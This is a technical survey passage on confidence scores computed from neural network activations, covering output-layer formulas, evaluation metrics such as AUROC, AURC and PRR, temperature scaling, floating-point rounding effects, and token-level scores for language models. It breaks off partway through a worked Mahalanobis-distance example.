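# Confidence scores from neural network activations: fixed formulas and learned estimators

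## What a confidence score is and how it is tested

A confidence score is a number computed for each answer a neural network gives, and it should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. A system can use the scores to act on high-confidence answers and pass the rest to a person or to a slower, better model. C. K. Chow wrote about this practice for character recognition in 1957, and researchers now call it selective classification or selective prediction.

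Confidence scores are needed because neural networks make confident errors, which are wrong answers given high probability. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes and tested it on 10,000 new ones. The network got 708 wrong, an accuracy of about 93%, but that figure doesn't show whether any particular photograph is among the 708. The network's activations may help identify the errors, using either a formula chosen in advance or a second, smaller model trained on past mistakes. Much of the research compares how reliable these two methods are, especially on data unlike the training data.

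### From features to probabilities

An image classifier has two parts. A long stack of layers, the feature extractor, turns the image into a list of numbers called features, written h. Gogulapati's network has 512 of them. One last linear layer turns the features into logits, one for each class:

z = W·h + b

W is a table of weights with one row per class, and b holds one constant per class, so each logit is a weighted sum of the same features plus an offset. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

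pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax turns logits of 4, 2 and 1 into probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the network predicts the class with the largest probability. Logits of 14, 12 and 11 would give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Each step from features to logits to probabilities discards information, which is why some confidence scores use the probabilities, some the logits and some the features.

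A language model ends in the same way, with a vocabulary of tokens (words or pieces of words) in place of the classes. To write an answer it repeats the computation for every token, each time taking the question and the answer so far as input. The features it holds for one token at one layer are a hidden state. An answer of twenty tokens therefore comes with twenty token probabilities, and with twenty hidden states at every layer. Anyone who wants one score for the whole answer has to combine them. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the sequence probability: tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 make an answer at about 0.68. For the hidden states, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, take the average over the answer's tokens. (The abbreviation MSP stands for maximum sequence probability in their work and for maximum softmax probability, the largest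 softmax output, in papers on images.)

Correctness is also harder to establish for generated text than for a class label, because a correct sentence can use words that the reference answer lacks. Stacey and colleagues mainly use AlignScore, a trained model that grades how well an answer agrees with the reference, and they repeat tests with word overlap, exact match and a language model as judge. One of them also compared pairs of answers by hand, without seeing the automatic grades. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 means that the automatic grade is always higher for the answer the human preferred. AlignScore reached 0.84 on two sets of short answers to questions but only 0.32 on news summaries. The sample was small, at 50 pairs per dataset. Still, tests of confidence scores on long text rely on an unreliable measure of correctness.

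### Fixed scores and learned estimators

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) defines a confidence score as any function whose continuous output is meant to separate a classifier's failures from its correct predictions. The score therefore need not be a probability or lie between 0 and 1. For example, it can be a distance with its sign reversed, so that smaller distances give higher confidence.

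The more important difference between scores is what has to be fitted before they can be computed, and Gogulapati's experiment covers the range. The maximum softmax probability needs no fitting. A distance score needs statistics of ordinary data. Gogulapati took 1,000 reference images, averaged the features of each class, and scored a new image by how far its features lay from the average of the class the network had chosen. The last type of score came from logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum into a probability. Gogulapati fitted its weights on another 1,000 images, each marked as an error or not.

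Scores of the first two types are fixed scores. Stored class averages depend on data, but nobody adjusts them to make errors stand out. The distinction between fixed and learned scores is not exact, because Gogulapati used a little information about correctness, though only to exclude misclassified images from the class averages. The logistic regression is a learned estimator because its parameters were chosen to predict mistakes. The network misclassified only 76 of the 1,000 images used to fit it. Learned estimators usually face this shortage on accurate networks, which provide few mistakes to learn from.

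Stacey and colleagues call fixed formulas "unsupervised" and learned estimators "supervised". Some methods in their comparison measure how far hidden states lie from stored training examples, then train a model to predict correctness from those distances. These methods are learned estimators, although fixed scores can use the same distances. A probe, which is a small model trained to predict a property such as correctness from another model's activations, is also a learned estimator.

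Fixed scores still require some labelled answers when a system uses them to decide which answers to accept. The system needs a threshold, and choosing one that keeps errors below, say, 5% takes a sample of answers known to be right or wrong. These labels set only the threshold and do not affect how the score ranks the answers.

### Three jobs for one number

Researchers use confidence scores for three purposes, and the same score can work well for one and badly for another. Failure detection means ranking a model's answers so that wrong ones get lower confidence than right ones. Out-of-distribution detection means distinguishing inputs that resemble the training data from inputs that don't, whether or not the model gets them right. Calibration means matching stated confidence to the observed frequency of right answers, so that 80% of the answers given at 0.8 confidence are right.

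Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary classifier that sorts photographs into apes and bears. Suppose it correctly answers "ape" for a breed of ape that was absent from its training data. The score should be high for failure detection, because the answer is right, but arguably low for out-of-distribution detection, because the photograph is unusual. Calibration doesn't determine the score for a single photograph, because it concerns frequencies over many answers. A score of 0.55 would be fine if 55% of the answers with that score were right. If the classifier instead labels an ordinary bear "ape", the score should be low for failure detection, but a high score counts as a success in a standard out-of-distribution test, because the photograph is of a familiar kind.

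A score can also rank answers well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. If three of five answers are right, a score of 0.6 for every answer is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among them. Scores of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 for the right answers and 0.96 and 0.95 for the wrong ones rank them perfectly, but badly overstate the chance that the last two are right. The standard measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. Jaeger and colleagues argue that anyone who only wants to filter answers can ignore it, because a threshold picked on a validation set works whether or not the scores can be interpreted as probabilities.

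The confusion has had practical consequences. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that many popular methods for calibration and out-of-distribution detection made failure detection worse. Calibration methods often brought average confidence into line with accuracy without better separating right answers from wrong ones, and methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs lowered confidence in correct answers on familiar inputs. In a small-scale test, Gogulapati (2026) similarly found that the distance to the class average, a relative of scores developed for out-of-distribution detection, ranked errors less well than the maximum softmax probability.

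A deployed system will receive both out-of-distribution inputs and familiar inputs that it misclassifies, so *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) scores them together and counts accepting either as a failure. This rule is sensible for out-of-distribution inputs that have no correct class, but it would be wrong for the unusual ape, which has one.

### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model or estimator and the data it receives in use. Failures are harder to detect under some shifts than others, depending on what has changed.

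Corrupting an image lowers its quality but leaves its content the same. Jaeger and colleagues use a standard set of 15 corruptions, each at five strengths. New subtypes of a known class still have a correct answer, but the examples look different, as with the unfamiliar breed of ape. Jaeger and colleagues group changes of source with new subtypes, for example medical images from a scanner or clinic that did not contribute training data. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tests a change of source. It fits learned combinations of scores on 3,080 patients from one collection, then tests them on held-out patients from that collection and on patients at outside hospitals.

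The ape-and-bear classifier can answer only "ape" or "bear", so every answer it gives for an image from a new class counts as a failure. The new class may belong to the same general subject, such as meerkats, or be unrelated to the task, such as house numbers. For this kind of shift, Jaeger and colleagues remove misclassified familiar images from the test, so the result reflects only how well a score separates images of new classes from correctly classified familiar images.

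For text, Stacey and colleagues define shift relative to the data that trained the estimator. They test on question answering and summarisation, using 1,800 training examples each time and varying where the examples come from. In the easiest setting, the training and test examples come from the same dataset. In the second, the training examples come from a range of other datasets, covering both the same task and a different one. The third uses a single other dataset for the same task, the fourth uses several datasets for a different task, and the fifth uses a single dataset for a different task. A fixed score such as sequence probability does not use the training examples, so its result is the same in all five settings and provides a baseline for measuring how much the learned estimators decline. The ordering of the settings is rough. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that a change of task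 usually also changes the subject, difficulty and answer length, and their design cannot separate the effects of these changes.

### Scoring the scores

Suppose a model gives five answers with confidence scores of 0.99 (right), 0.95 (right), 0.90 (wrong), 0.80 (right) and 0.60 (wrong). How good is the score?

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random right answer scores above a random wrong one. Three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs. The right answer scores higher in every pair except the one that matches the right answer at 0.80 with the wrong one at 0.90. AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance level is 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

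AUROC doesn't measure how often the model is wrong. If two more wrong answers are added to the list, with scores of 0.10 and 0.05, accuracy falls from 60% to 43%, yet AUROC rises to 11/12 because both new errors score below every correct answer. Jaeger and colleagues raise this problem for methods that alter the classifier while producing a score, because such a method can cause extra mistakes and then raise its AUROC by detecting them.

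AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, brings accuracy back in. Coverage is the share of answers that the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those. To compute AURC, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, average the selective risk over every possible threshold. In the example, the system accepts one answer, then two, and so on down the ranking:

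| Answers accepted | Last one added | Error rate | Error rate with the best possible ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99, right | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.95, right | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.90, wrong | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80, right | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 0.60, wrong | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| Average (AURC) | | 0.197 | 0.13 |

A lower AURC is better. Even a perfect ranking cannot reach zero here, because after the three right answers are accepted, only wrong ones remain. Geifman and colleagues subtract the AURC of a perfect ranking and call the remainder excess AURC, which is about 0.067 here. With the two extra errors, AURC rises to 0.294, so it does reflect that the model is worse.

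With so small a sample, the AURC depends on how it is calculated. Jaeger and colleagues join the points of the curve with straight lines instead of averaging them, which lowers the AURC from 0.197 to 0.157. Geifman and colleagues also approximate the best possible AURC as r + (1 − r)·ln(1 − r), where r is the overall error rate. This formula is accurate on 10,000 test images (0.04800 against an exact 0.04802), but on the five answers it gives 0.094 when the exact value is 0.13.

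A more serious objection is that AURC gives too much weight to confident errors. In the example, the wrong answer at 0.90 contributes 0.157 of the AURC of 0.197, and the one at 0.60 contributes only 0.04. An error ranked high stays in the accepted set at almost every threshold, and it counts most when that set is small. If the first wrong answer's score rises from 0.90 to 0.995, putting it at the top of the list, AUROC falls to 0.5, which is chance level. AURC rises to 0.497, which is worse than the 0.4 that random ordering would give on average.

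Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found the same effect on real images. In one comparison AURC favoured the method with the lower accuracy and the poorer ranking, because four of its rival's 446 errors had very high confidence. Those errors, moreover, were on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled to begin with. Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the accepted errors by the number of all answers instead of the accepted ones, which removes the extra weight at the top. With a for accuracy, it comes to

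AUGRC = (1 − AUROC)·a·(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

or 0.12 for the five answers. Switching to it changed the top three of thirteen scores on five of six datasets. AURC has nonetheless stayed in use: *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applies the same average to language models, and *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports excess AURC for invented facts. Whether a heavy penalty for confident errors is a flaw depends on the use. Someone who will act only on the few most confident answers has good reason to care most about mistakes there.

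Studies of generated text often report PRR, the prediction-rejection ratio. It follows the average quality of the remaining answers as a system rejects the least confident ones, and places the area under that curve between two reference points, random rejection at 0 and perfect rejection at 1:

PRR = (area for the score − area for random) / (area for perfect − area for random)

When answers are either right or wrong, quality is one minus the error rate, so PRR can be computed from the figures above. Random rejection leaves an average error rate of 0.4, and PRR is (0.4 − 0.197) / (0.4 − 0.13), or about 0.75. A negative PRR means the ranking is worse than random. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) reports the same measure on a reversed scale, as a relative AURC where 0 is perfect and 1 is random. PRR suits text because it also accepts graded quality, as *Efficient Hallucination Detection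 for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) points out, whereas AUROC requires every answer to be right or wrong.

Papers compute PRR in different ways. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) replaces each rejected answer with a correct one and keeps it in the count, which gives 0.67 on the five answers. *ReDAct* (2026) stops rejecting once half the answers are gone, on the grounds that heavy rejection artificially inflates quality, and the 2025 paper on attention heads does the same because few real systems could tolerate rejecting more. Averaging over only the steps that keep five, four and three answers lowers the example's PRR to 0.39. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses the whole curve. The same ranking of five answers can therefore score 0.75, 0.67 or 0.39, and PRRs from different papers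 are comparable only if the papers drew the curve the same way.

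## Scores computed from the output layer

Some of the earliest confidence scores for neural networks used only the outputs of the last layer. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained a network to read handwritten zip codes. It had ten output units, one per digit, and no softmax. The training target was +1 for the correct digit's unit and −1 for the other nine.

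The network misread 3.4% of the test digits. To bring errors down to 1%, LeCun and colleagues accepted an answer only if the largest output was above one threshold, the second largest was below another, and the difference between them was above a third. This meant rejecting 5.7% of all the test digits, or 9% of the handwritten ones. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the thresholds were chosen using the test set. About a quarter of the original errors were due to wrong labels, which no confidence score can be expected to catch.

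### Scores from the probabilities

The standard score today is the maximum softmax probability:

maximum softmax probability = maxₖ pₖ

It takes the softmax output at face value, as the chance that the answer is right. Only the winning class counts, so a top probability of 0.5 gets the same score whether one rival has 0.49 or five hundred classes have 0.001 each. The softmax margin subtracts the second-largest probability from the largest:

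softmax margin = p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎

It is 0.01 in the first case and 0.499 in the second, so it gives more confidence to an answer with no strong rival. Entropy uses all the probabilities:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy, H, is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when K classes share it equally. High entropy means low confidence, so the confidence score is −H. In the example, where the top class has probability 0.5, entropy is about 0.74 when the rival has 0.49 and a third class has 0.01, but 3.8 when five hundred classes share the remainder equally. The entropy score is therefore higher in the first case, whereas the margin is higher in the second.

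DOCTOR, a method from 2021, has two scores, each of which is compared with a threshold. The first is (1 − Σₖ pₖ²) / Σₖ pₖ², where Σₖ pₖ² is the chance that two labels drawn independently from the softmax probabilities agree. The second is (1 − maxₖ pₖ) / maxₖ pₖ. Each ratio falls as its denominator rises, so the first score gives the same confidence ranking as Σₖ pₖ², and the second gives the same ranking as the maximum softmax probability. Cattelan and Silva (2023) point out this equivalence in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*.

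Generalised entropy adds an adjustable exponent γ between 0 and 1:

G = Σₖ pₖ^γ (1 − pₖ)^γ

The confidence score is −G. With γ = 1, G equals 1 − Σₖ pₖ², which is DOCTOR's first quantity. Small exponents magnify small probabilities. With γ = 0.1, a class with probability 0.001 adds 0.50 to G but only 0.007 to ordinary entropy. The idea is that the network assigns almost all the probability to one class for familiar images, so even slight departures from that pattern are informative. When there are many classes, the sum usually covers only the most probable ones, so that hundreds of negligible probabilities don't dominate it.

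These scores can rank answers differently when there are three or more classes, but with two classes they all give the same ranking, because the top probability determines the other one.

### Scores from the logits

Because softmax depends only on differences, the logits (5, 1, 0) and (10, 6, 5) give the same probabilities, with 0.976 for the top class, although the second set is larger by 5 throughout. Two scores keep this common offset:

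maximum logit = maxₖ zₖ

energy = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Lower energy means more confidence, so the confidence score is the energy with its sign reversed. That score is 5.02 for the first set of logits and 10.02 for the second. A third score, the logit margin z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎, is 4 for both because it too depends only on differences between logits.

Keeping the offset may help with out-of-distribution detection, because unfamiliar images often produce weaker features and hence smaller logits, and softmax hides part of that difference. Energy also has a probabilistic interpretation. If exp(zₖ) is treated as an unnormalised density for the image together with class k, summing over the classes gives an unnormalised density for the image itself, which should be low for unusual images. However, ordinary classifier training doesn't ensure that this interpretation holds. The training loss depends only on the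 softmax output, so adding 5 to every logit doesn't change the loss. Any information the offset carries about familiarity is therefore a by-product of how networks learn.

The scores are connected by a simple identity:

−energy = maximum logit − log(maximum softmax probability)

If two images have the same maximum logit, the one with the lower top softmax probability gets the higher energy score. Logits of (8, 0, 0) give a top probability of 0.999 and an energy score of 8.00. Logits of (8, 7.9, 0) give two classes nearly equal probability, so the top probability is only 0.52, but the energy score is 8.64.

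Different formulas can also rank the same pair of answers in opposite orders, as the last two columns here show:

| Score | (5, 1, 0) | (10, 6, 5) | (3, 2, −10) | (3, 1.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Softmax margin | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Entropy (lower is more confident) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Σₖ pₖ² (DOCTOR's first score) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
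| Logit margin | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Maximum logit | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Energy, sign reversed | 5.02 | 10.02 | 3.31 | 3.37 |

The maximum softmax probability, entropy and DOCTOR's first score indicate higher confidence for the logits (3, 2, −10), where the third class is practically ruled out, than for (3, 1.5, 1.5). The two margins and the energy score indicate the reverse, and the maximum logit is the same for both.

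### Chow's rule

There is a theoretical reason to prefer the maximum softmax probability. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a rejected answer costs c (between 0 and 1), and a right answer costs nothing. If P(y|x) is the true probability that input x belongs to class y, then the expected cost of answering with the most probable class is 1 − max P(y|x). Rejecting is cheaper whenever this exceeds c, so the best policy is to answer only when

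max P(y|x) ≥ 1 − c

Under Chow's rule (1970), a system with c = 0.1, for instance, should answer only when the true probability is at least 0.9. Lowering c raises the threshold but doesn't change the ranking of inputs, so if the softmax output equals the true class probabilities, no other score computed from the input can do better on average.

A trained network's softmax outputs generally don't match the true class probabilities. The usual training loss, the average of −log p for the correct class, is smallest in expectation when they do match, but reaching that minimum would require unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network. A real network has a finite training set, which it often classifies almost perfectly. It can then reduce the loss further by making its logits larger, which pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1 whether or not its accuracy on new images justifies this. Cattelan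 and Silva add that developers often select models by validation accuracy, which doesn't depend on whether the probabilities are sensible. Some training methods also replace the correct labels with softened ones, so even a perfectly trained network would not output the true probabilities. Probabilities learned from one population of inputs may also be wrong for another, and networks can be overconfident on inputs far from their training data.

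Calibrated scores can still fail to distinguish more reliable answers from less reliable ones. If half of the answers have a 0.6 chance of being right and the rest are certain to be right, a score of 0.8 for every answer is calibrated but ranks the two halves equally. Zhu and colleagues use a standard decomposition of a network's expected loss into three parts. The calibration loss measures the gap between scores and observed frequencies, the grouping loss measures how much true probabilities vary among inputs with the same score, and the remainder is the unavoidable uncertainty in the labels. Recalibration can remove the calibration loss while leaving the grouping loss unchanged.

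### Temperature and the order of answers

Temperature scaling is the most common way to recalibrate a trained classifier. It divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax, where T is normally the value that minimises the loss on held-out data. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them, but the predicted class stays the same.

Temperature scaling preserves the ranking of answers by maximum softmax probability when there are two classes, but can change it when there are more. For the logits (3, 2, −10) and (3, 1.5, 1.5), the top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.69 at temperature 1, but 0.88 and 0.91 at temperature 0.5, so the second answer overtakes the first. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, write that temperature scaling improves calibration without changing this ranking,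 but the claim about ranking is false in general.

The reason becomes clear if the top probability is written in terms of the gaps dⱼ between the largest logit and each of the others:

max p = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/T))

With two classes there is only one gap, and a larger gap gives a larger probability at every temperature. With more classes, T determines how much each gap matters. At low temperatures the smallest gap dominates the sum, and the ranking approaches that of the logit margin. At high temperatures exp(−dⱼ/T) is close to 1 − dⱼ/T, and the ranking approaches that of the average gap. The first answer's gaps are 1 and 13, and the second's are 1.5 and 1.5. The second answer has the larger margin and ranks higher below a temperature of about 0.72, while the first has the larger average gap and ranks higher above it.

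*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes and three images, whose order is A, B, C at temperature 1; B, A, C at 0.3; and A, C, B at 3. Temperature never reorders answers ranked by the maximum logit or the logit margin, because it divides all of those scores by the same number. Isotonic regression, another recalibration method, can give two answers equal scores but never reverses their order, because it applies a non-decreasing function to the finished confidence score.

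How much the reordering matters depends on the classifier. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, found that temperature scaling usually raised AUROC across 523 image classifiers. An earlier version of the study, *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?* (2022), covered 484 classifiers, and those whose AUROC improved tended to have fitted temperatures below 1. By contrast, Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested three networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling made the networks much better calibrated but left excess AURC largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced excess AURC the most.

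Zhu and colleagues obtained a similar result on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. For one network, fitting the temperature on validation data lowered AUROC from 0.908 to 0.892, and even the best temperature, chosen using the test labels, raised it only to 0.909. A very high temperature can cause a larger drop. In *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), dividing the logits by a temperature of about 15 lowered AUROC from 0.841 to 0.789. Most of the drop came between temperatures of 1 and 10, and the curve then levelled off, as expected if the scores had come to rank inputs by the average gap between the largest logit and the others.

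These findings are compatible. Lower temperatures help classifiers that spread too much probability over unlikely classes by reducing those classes' influence on the ranking. Overconfident classifiers need a temperature above 1 for calibration, which increases the influence of unlikely classes.

### When better calibration makes detection worse

Training methods that improve calibration can harm failure prediction more than temperature scaling does. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary training with several of these methods. Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower value and divides the remainder among the other classes. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently.

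On CIFAR-10, a 110-layer network had an AUROC of 90.8 after ordinary training, 86.9 after mixup and 81.9 after label smoothing, although mixup reduced expected calibration error from 4.1% to 3.0%. Focal loss reduced calibration error further, to 1.6%, and left AUROC almost unchanged at 90.7. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, AUROC fell only slightly, from 85.9 after ordinary training to 85.7 with mixup, 85.1 with label smoothing and 84.8 with focal loss.

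Zhu and colleagues attribute the harm to how these methods correct overconfidence. The methods lower confidence on all examples, including the easy ones that the network gets right, which erases some of the difference between easy and hard examples. In their plots, confidence on correct answers falls during training and overlaps more with confidence on errors.

The trade-off can be avoided. In the same paper, combining two techniques that steer training towards "flat" solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, raised AUROC to 93.8 and reduced calibration error to 0.5%. Unlike a new formula, this requires retraining the classifier.

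### Do the logit scores find errors better?

Including the offset that softmax discards seems to make it harder to detect errors on familiar images. In their 2024 follow-up, Zhu and colleagues tested energy and the maximum logit on the same kind of network. On CIFAR-10, AUROC was 90.1 for the maximum softmax probability, 84.7 for energy and 85.0 for the maximum logit, compared with 84.9, 76.8 and 77.7 on CIFAR-100.

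They explain this by comparing Chow's rule with the best rule for out-of-distribution detection, which accepts an image when its density among familiar data is high enough relative to its density among unfamiliar data. An image halfway between two familiar classes can easily pass that test, although the classifier has only an even chance of getting it right. The logits (8, 7.9, 0) show the same conflict.

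The maximum softmax probability is not always the best choice, however. Cattelan and Silva compared output-layer scores on 84 ready-made ImageNet classifiers, using a normalised AURC that is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. They also tried transforming the logits first, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their p-norm:

z′ = (z − mean(z)) / ‖z − mean(z)‖ₚ, where ‖v‖ₚ = (Σₖ |vₖ|^p)^(1/p)

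The confidence score is then the largest entry of z′. Subtracting the mean removes the common offset, as softmax does, but dividing by the norm also removes the overall scale, so (5, 1, 0), (10, 6, 5) and (10, 2, 0) all get the same score.

The results fell into two groups, represented here by the two classifiers that Cattelan and Silva examined in detail:

| Score (normalised AURC, lower is better) | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
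|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| The same, temperature fitted for calibration | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| The same, temperature fitted to minimise AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Entropy | 0.597 | 0.197 |
| Maximum logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Maximum logit after normalisation | 0.169 | 0.202 |

VGG16 is an older and less accurate network, and no other score was noticeably better than its maximum softmax probability. EfficientNet-V2-XL is much more accurate, but its maximum softmax probability ranks its answers badly. With that score, the error rate on accepted answers stays above 5% however many answers a system rejects. After normalisation, a system can reach a 2% error rate while accepting 55% of the images. Of the 84 classifiers, 58 gained appreciably from the new scores.

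Cattelan and Silva found that classifiers with very confident outputs tended to rank their answers well, while those with more evenly distributed confidence had the most to gain from a different score. They had expected overconfidence to be the cause of poor ranking. They suspected soft-label training, such as label smoothing and mixup, but had not established the cause. If a classifier gives too much probability to its least likely classes, the best scores depend mainly on the few largest logits, as scores do when they use the logit margin, a low temperature or a large p.

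The normalised score also falls between fixed scores and learned estimators, because its single parameter, p, is chosen using right and wrong answers. Cattelan and Silva chose p by minimising AURC on held-out images with known labels, and fewer than 500 images were enough to set it almost optimally on ImageNet. The logit margin needs no labelled data and obtained most of the benefit on EfficientNet-V2-XL.

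### Probabilities that round to one

Rounding can also make a score fail. Computers usually store a network's outputs as 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits. Once the largest logit exceeds all the others by about 17, the largest softmax probability rounds to exactly 1. All answers beyond that point get the same score, even if their logits differ widely. The same happens at a gap of about 8 in 16-bit arithmetic and about 37 in 64-bit arithmetic.

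Jaeger and colleagues stored logits in 16 bits to save disk space and noticed that their softmax scores got worse. They then found that the standard 32 bits were not enough either. For a vision transformer, a type of network that produces very confident outputs, AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 69.3 with 16-bit softmax, 85.9 with 32-bit and 94.9 with 64-bit. The network and its predictions were the same each time, with 98.8% accuracy. At 32 bits, 82% of the top probabilities had been rounded to 1. A smaller, less confident convolutional network had an AUROC of 93.7 at both 32 and 64 bits.

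This matters for comparisons between scores. A new method may appear to beat the maximum softmax probability by several points when it has only avoided the rounding. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting logits to 64 bits before the softmax, or dividing them by a temperature first, although the second remedy can also reorder the answers. Another way round the problem is to compute the log-odds of the top class directly from the logits:

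log(max p / (1 − max p)) = z₍₁₎ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), summing over all classes except the top one

This gives the same ranking as the exact maximum softmax probability and does not pile up at 1.

### Scores for generated text

All these formulas apply to a single token of generated text, with the vocabulary in place of the classes. The scores for whole answers differ mainly in how they combine the tokens. For a question x and an answer made up of tokens y₁, …, yₙ, the sequence probability is

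P(y|x) = Πᵢ p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The product shrinks as the answer grows. Five tokens at 0.95 each give 0.77, while twenty give 0.36, so a long answer can rank below a short one although the model was equally sure of every token. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging the log-probabilities over the n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁))

Both of those answers have a perplexity of 1.05. Lower perplexity means more confidence, and a model that gave every token a probability of 1 would reach the minimum of 1. For answers of equal length, perplexity and sequence probability give the same ranking.

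Averaging over tokens can hide a single doubtful one. A twenty-token answer with nineteen tokens at probability 0.99 and one at 0.1 has a perplexity of 1.13. An answer whose tokens all have probability 0.88 has almost the same perplexity, 1.14. If the token at 0.1 is the name or date that answers the question, the first answer is probably much less reliable.

Token entropy applies the entropy formula to the whole vocabulary at each step:

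Hᵢ = −Σᵥ p(v | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) log p(v | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The mean or maximum of Hᵢ over the answer's tokens then gives one score for the whole answer. Entropy measures how spread out the token probabilities are, regardless of which token the model picked. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 whichever one appears in the answer, but the probability of the chosen token is either 0.9 or 0.1. This difference matters when a system samples tokens at random instead of always taking the most probable one.

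Even with Chow's rule, all these scores are limited because a token probability estimates how likely the text is to continue with that token, not how likely the answer is to be right. If "TV" and "television" are both correct and a model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the answer "TV" scores 0.5 although the model has put a total of 0.9 on correct answers.

Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, measured how much such splitting affects confidence scores. They grouped tokens in advance by the similarity of their vector representations in the model. At each step, they added the probabilities of all tokens in the chosen token's group and of any other tokens that match the beginning of the remaining answer, as "tele" does for "television". They then multiplied these sums, as in sequence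 probability. The method needs no labelled answers, so it is still a fixed score.

They tested it on six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. Plain sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.89 on TriviaQA, 0.73 to 0.79 on Natural Questions, and 0.70 to 0.75 on WebQuestions. Grouping improved all eighteen results, by 0.01 to 0.02 on TriviaQA and by 0.03 to 0.06 on Natural Questions. Differences in wording therefore account for some of the ranking errors, but even with grouping no model exceeded 0.83 on Natural Questions or 0.77 on WebQuestions.

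## Scores computed from hidden layers

The output layer discards some of the information in the features. Gogulapati's network turns 512 features into 10 logits, so the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. No output-layer score can detect such a change. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that may confidently label a photograph of a crab "clapping", although its training data contained nothing like a crab. The features of such an image may be unusual even when its logits are ordinary.

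Researchers designed most hidden-layer scores for out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising unfamiliar images such as the crab. The usual measure is the false positive rate at 95% (FPR95), the share of unfamiliar images that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones. It is 0% for a perfect score and about 95% for a random one. Studies also report AUROC, which here measures how well a score separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, rather than right answers from wrong ones.

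### Distance to the class averages

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from a class average, relative to how much features normally vary in that direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned it into a confidence score. They run the training images through the finished network, store the mean μ_c of each class's features, and compute one covariance matrix S for all classes together. S is the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over the training images, where c is the image's own class. The (squared) distance to class c and the confidence score are then

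d_c(h) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

confidence = −min_c d_c(h)

Consider a network with two features and two classes. Class A's training features are (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with mean (0, 0). Class B's have the same pattern around (10, 0). Both classes vary more along the rising diagonal than across it, and

S = [2.5, 1.5; 1.5, 2.5]

S⁻¹ = [0.625, −0.375; −0.375, 0.625]

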